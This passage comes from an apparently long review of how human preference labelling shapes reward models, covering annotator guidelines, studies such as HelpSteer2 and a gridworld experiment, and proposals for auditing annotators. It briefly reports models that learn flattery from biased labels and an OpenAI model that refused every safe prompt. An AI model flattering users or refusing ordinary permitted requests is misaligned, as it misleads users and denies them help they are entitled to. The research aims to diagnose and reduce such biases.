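The simulation used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had scored each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated annotator multiplied the four scores by its own weights, added the results and chose the answer with the higher total. The expert, called Alice, had weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. If two answers differed only in verbosity, with scores of 3 and 1, Alice would give the wordier one a total 0.66 lower and reject it, while an annotator with a verbosity weight of +0.33 would choose it.

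Alice labelled 432 pairs, while Bob, the annotator in need of guidance, labelled 8,218 with different weights. The researchers then adjusted Bob's weights in three steps:

1. They trained a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. They calculated whether each of his labels made the reward model better or worse at predicting Alice's choices.
3. They used a standard classifier to find the weights that best separated his helpful labels from his harmful ones, and gave Bob those weights.

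Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2%. As few as 50 of Alice's labels improved his weights. Two simpler methods, which sorted his labels by their distance from Alice's pairs, made his feedback worse.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes real annotators hard to guide. Alice and Bob always agree on how correct or wordy an answer is, and differ only in how much weight they give each quality. Changing those weights would not help a person who overlooks a false claim because it is well written. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real annotators would not revise their approach by studying thousands of scores. They might look at a few of their most harmful labels instead. No person received the guidance, so it is unknown whether that would help.

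Alice is also an expert only in a narrow sense. Her weights are those HelpSteer2's developers found to work best on RewardBench, so the experiment moved Bob towards the benchmark's standard for a good answer. A developer using real experts would first have to check that those experts don't share the bias.

### Training people and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied people, though with a simple video game rather than chatbot answers. Participants learned to drive a vehicle around a grid. They lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

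People can sensibly compare paths by the points earned so far or by the quality of the driving. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a score of −1, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a score of −3. The first path has the better score so far, but it ends six squares further from the goal and will lose six more points getting there, so overall it is four points worse. An algorithm that assumes people judge by points earned so far will learn the wrong lesson if they are judging the quality of the driving.

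The researchers tried to make people use one standard or the other without changing the value of anything in the game. They showed people the relevant number for each path, with about 40 people in each group, and choices moved towards the intended standard. Showing these numbers isn't practical for real feedback, because a developer who already knew the correct score wouldn't need the label.

Training people to calculate the number themselves also worked, with ten people per group. In a different game, participants trained to count immediate points kept doing so, but training in the harder standard had no measurable effect on participants' choices. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the group trained in the harder standard did report more trouble concentrating.

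Rewording the question had smaller effects. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards counting points, while asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a third wording moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers had not intended. With nine or ten people per group, the study could have detected only fairly large effects.

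Labels that follow the intended standard more closely don't always produce a better reward. People trained to count immediate points did so more consistently than the untrained group, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the standard, which leaves some rewards undetermined however carefully people apply it.

They could detect this failure because they had set the game's rewards themselves. A developer who rewords a question about chatbot answers has no such check and may replace one bias with another without noticing. The two standards are also the same in most chatbot training, because it treats a whole answer as one step. The broader lesson probably still applies to chatbots, since the same people with the same values can give different labels depending on how they are trained and what they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues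 also cite evidence that people sometimes override their judgement when they know their choices will train a system, so even explaining the purpose of the work may change the labels.

### Guidelines that discount length

Some developers already tell annotators to penalise padding. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines that Nvidia gave to annotators hired through Scale AI. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and could not declare a tie.

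Annotators had to prioritise following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Under clarity, Nvidia told them to penalise "unnecessary verbosity" and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. It also addressed flattery and hedging by telling them to favour answers that challenged a false premise, or that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure of a fact, which the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test could not do.

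The style rules favour both brevity and better formatting, which can conflict, and they rank formatting higher. In one published example, a long account of photosynthesis with numbered steps and bullet points beats three short paragraphs that also answer the question correctly. The justification given to annotators praises the longer answer's style, formatting and "additional facts". In another example, an answer about renewable energy wins because of its additional information. An annotator who learned from these examples could reasonably conclude that longer, formatted answers usually win.

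The scale of judgements strengthens this effect. The rule to prefer the shorter answer applies only to near-ties, which annotators mark "slightly better", while a major difference in formatting can justify "much better", the same mark as a correct answer against a wrong one. One of the reward models that Nvidia trained uses these marks as multipliers in the loss:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

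Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair decided by formatting can therefore count three times as much as a pair decided by brevity. This version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and Nvidia's best reward model used it.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Correctness came up in 61.4% of them, verbosity in 23.6%, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors related to flattery in 1.4%. The researchers take the low figures for style and flattery as a sign that the guidelines kept annotators focused on substance.

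That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no comparable group worked without the guidelines. Annotators who have just read that correctness matters most will tend to give correctness as their reason, whatever influenced their choice. The style category covers qualities such as friendliness, humour and authority but excludes structure, which the classifier counted separately and found in 13.5% of the reasons. Most of the 1.4% for flattery concerned answers that matched the user's writing style, and only 0.3% concerned agreement with the user's stated views.

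High agreement between annotators doesn't settle the question either. The raw labels scored 0.489 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely, which raised the score to 0.843. Selecting similar judgements is bound to raise agreement, and it wouldn't remove a preference for long answers that most annotators shared.

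*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the next dataset in the series, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of annotators' training from the effects of other factors. It contains more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators, who used an extended version of the earlier guidelines. In some parts of the data, annotators mostly gave firm judgements, while in others their ratings clustered around "slightly better" or they disagreed about which answer was better.

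| Data | Source of the prompts | Annotators hired through | Typical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | WildChat | Scale AI | Firm |
| Science and technology | WildChat | Scale AI | Firm |
| Code | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Firm |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | Weak |
| HelpSteer2 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Weak |

The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. They also mention that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI's annotators gave weak judgements in HelpSteer2, and the code prompts produced firm judgements even though they came from the older collection. Having both companies label a few hundred of the same pairs would show how much the annotators' training matters.

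Developers can also create a habit on purpose through their annotation guidelines. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia asked annotators who judged code to consider whether it had enough comments. If a model trained on this data fills its code with comments, an outsider might attribute the habit to the annotators' taste when they were following instructions.

### Changing the answers people compare

A developer who doubts that people can ignore length can show them answers of equal length to compare, so that a preference for length can't affect the labels. The Olmo team did something similar with machine-labelled data when it capped the difference in length between answers at 100 tokens, and the resulting model wrote shorter answers.

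A reward model trained only on pairs matched for length will still have to score answers of different lengths, and it may keep whatever length bias the base model had. Tie training avoids this problem because its randomly labelled pairs differ in length.

Deliberately varying the answers is more informative when the developer doesn't know why annotators choose long ones. Suppose each question has a short answer, a padded version with the same facts, and a third version as long as the padded one but with more facts. Annotators who choose the fuller version over the short answer but reject the padded one want detail. If they choose both over the short answer, length itself is probably influencing them. Many people may well reject the padding, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly did.

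Choosing the right pairs can also reduce the number of labels needed. In their personalisation experiment, Movva and colleagues compared randomly picked conversations with those whose answers differed most in their use of prose or lists. With only a few conversations per person, the latter improved predictions more. The same approach should help a developer who suspects a bias, since the developer learns little from pairs that barely differ in the suspected feature. But pairs chosen this way would make the feature seem to matter more often than it does in ordinary use, so the developer should keep a random sample as well.

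### Separating the person who asks from the person who judges

Shapira and colleagues propose changing who labels each pair. They conjecture that reward models learn to favor flattery more when people judge answers to their own prompts than when strangers judge them. Nobody has tested this.

The reasoning is that people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 45% of the time. If a user who holds the belief also labels the answers, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If strangers label them and one in five shares the belief, it wins 50% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45%). Changing who labels the answers therefore cuts the reward gap from 0.85 to zero without improving anyone's judgement.

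The benefit would be smaller for a widespread misconception, because most strangers would hold it too, or if annotators choose agreeing answers because they seem kinder, which Shapira and colleagues consider another possible cause. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, people judging answers to someone else's mistaken beliefs still sometimes preferred the flattering one, so separating the two roles would not remove the whole problem.

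Having strangers rate the answers would also have a drawback, because they would have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, such as whether "help me with this email" calls for a correction or a complete rewrite. For personal advice, the writer may be the only one who can tell whether an answer fits their circumstances.

Existing datasets can't show whether people who wrote a prompt are more likely than strangers to choose answers that agree with the writer's mistakes. Visitors to Arena and compar:IA judge answers to their own prompts, while HelpSteer's annotators judge answers to other people's, but these groups also differ in their pay, their instructions and the answers they see. A fair test would have the writer and several strangers label the same pairs under the same guidelines, then compare how often writers and strangers chose those answers.

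### Keeping records of working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want developers to check whether sustained strain changes what annotators reward. If strain affected 20% of the labels and raised the chance of choosing an emotionally validating answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance across all labels would rise by 3 points.

Shared working conditions would make that shift harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and the correlation between the judgements within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent annotators is the real number divided by

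1 + (n − 1)ρ

For groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling.

The proposed audit would look for changes in each person's choices during a shift and over several months. This requires an identifier for each annotator, the time of each judgement and a history of the distressing material each annotator has seen. It also requires records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, because an annotator might start preference labelling after hours of reviewing violent content. The dates of changes to the guidelines and models are needed because a new rule could produce the same jump in the labels as a stressful week. Public datasets sometimes include timestamps, less often identifiers, and rarely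 the rest.

Strain on annotators would be an unlikely cause if their choices stayed stable over a shift, after adjusting for prompt subject, model version and guidelines. The researchers predict that a model affected by strained annotators would be unusually validating when users are distressed, but not when they ask neutral factual questions. If the model were equally warm everywhere, that would be better explained by ordinary training for friendliness.

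Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned but not run a pilot study that would compare three stages of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts to see whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference data, so even a clear result would not be evidence about people under strain. Testing the hypothesis itself requires a vendor's records or an experiment that varies working conditions, and the researchers warn that deliberately exposing annotators to distress would need ethical review.

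The audit could be worthwhile even if strain turns out not to matter, because the same records would help a developer trace other biases to their source.

### The case for correcting labels later

Termignon and colleagues, who developed compar:IA, argue that many biases towards length, formatting and flattery are hard to prevent during collection because they reflect "underlying human judgment tendencies rather than annotation errors". They publish the votes so that other researchers can study and correct the biases afterwards. Shapira and colleagues also think that removing human bias at the source is often infeasible, and propose a penalty on the reward instead.

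Correcting later has the practical advantage of leaving the original labels intact. Developers can choose whether to remove the effect of length from compar:IA's votes, and can change their minds. If the site had told visitors to ignore length, nobody could recover what they would have chosen otherwise, and the site would have been less useful for studying how the public judges chatbots.

But later corrections can use only what compar:IA recorded, and because the site has no user accounts, they can't single out careless voters. The mix of voters is also changing. A French digital-skills programme has added the site to its AI curriculum, and the site's developers expect more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026. If students prefer a different style, the average vote will shift, and nobody will be able to adjust for it because the site doesn't ask about age or occupation. Termignon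 and colleagues are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds, which would help, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Changing how feedback is collected can affect annotators' tendencies even when those tendencies are not errors. The participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' game were not making mistakes when they judged paths by the quality of the driving, yet training changed their choices. Whether it is better to act during collection or afterwards depends on the fault. A developer can adjust for a known preference for length later if the data contains enough variation, but missing comparisons and records are much harder to make up for once the annotators have gone.

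Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports feedback from explicit rules or model oversight, which would not inherit annotators' biases. But model judges have their own biases, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with flattery.

### Following a repair through to the finished model

A complete test would start with a habit in a trained model, identify a cause, change how people give feedback, train a new model and check whether the habit was gone. None of the experiments by Movva, Min, Hatgis-Kessell or Wang and their colleagues covers all these steps.

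OpenAI came close to providing an example of diagnosis leading to better feedback when it repaired the data behind the model that refused every safe prompt, but it added refusals from a prepared list instead of sending annotators back with better instructions. The Olmo team also trained a new model after making its change, but no human annotators had judged its preference pairs.

The HelpSteer2 rule about length would suit a complete test. Two groups of annotators could label the same pairs, with only one group told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. If the longer answer won 56% of the time without the rule and 53% with it, the developer would need about 4,300 labelled pairs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if annotators within a group influenced one another or shared the same training.

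Training can magnify a difference of three percentage points, so even a gap that small may justify the expense. In the idealised formula for RLHF, with a tilt strength of 5 and a base policy that writes long answers 30% of the time, a 56% preference for long answers would raise that rate to 59%, and a 53% preference would raise it to 44%. Real training might produce a much smaller difference, so the developer would have to train several models on each set of labels and measure the length of their answers.
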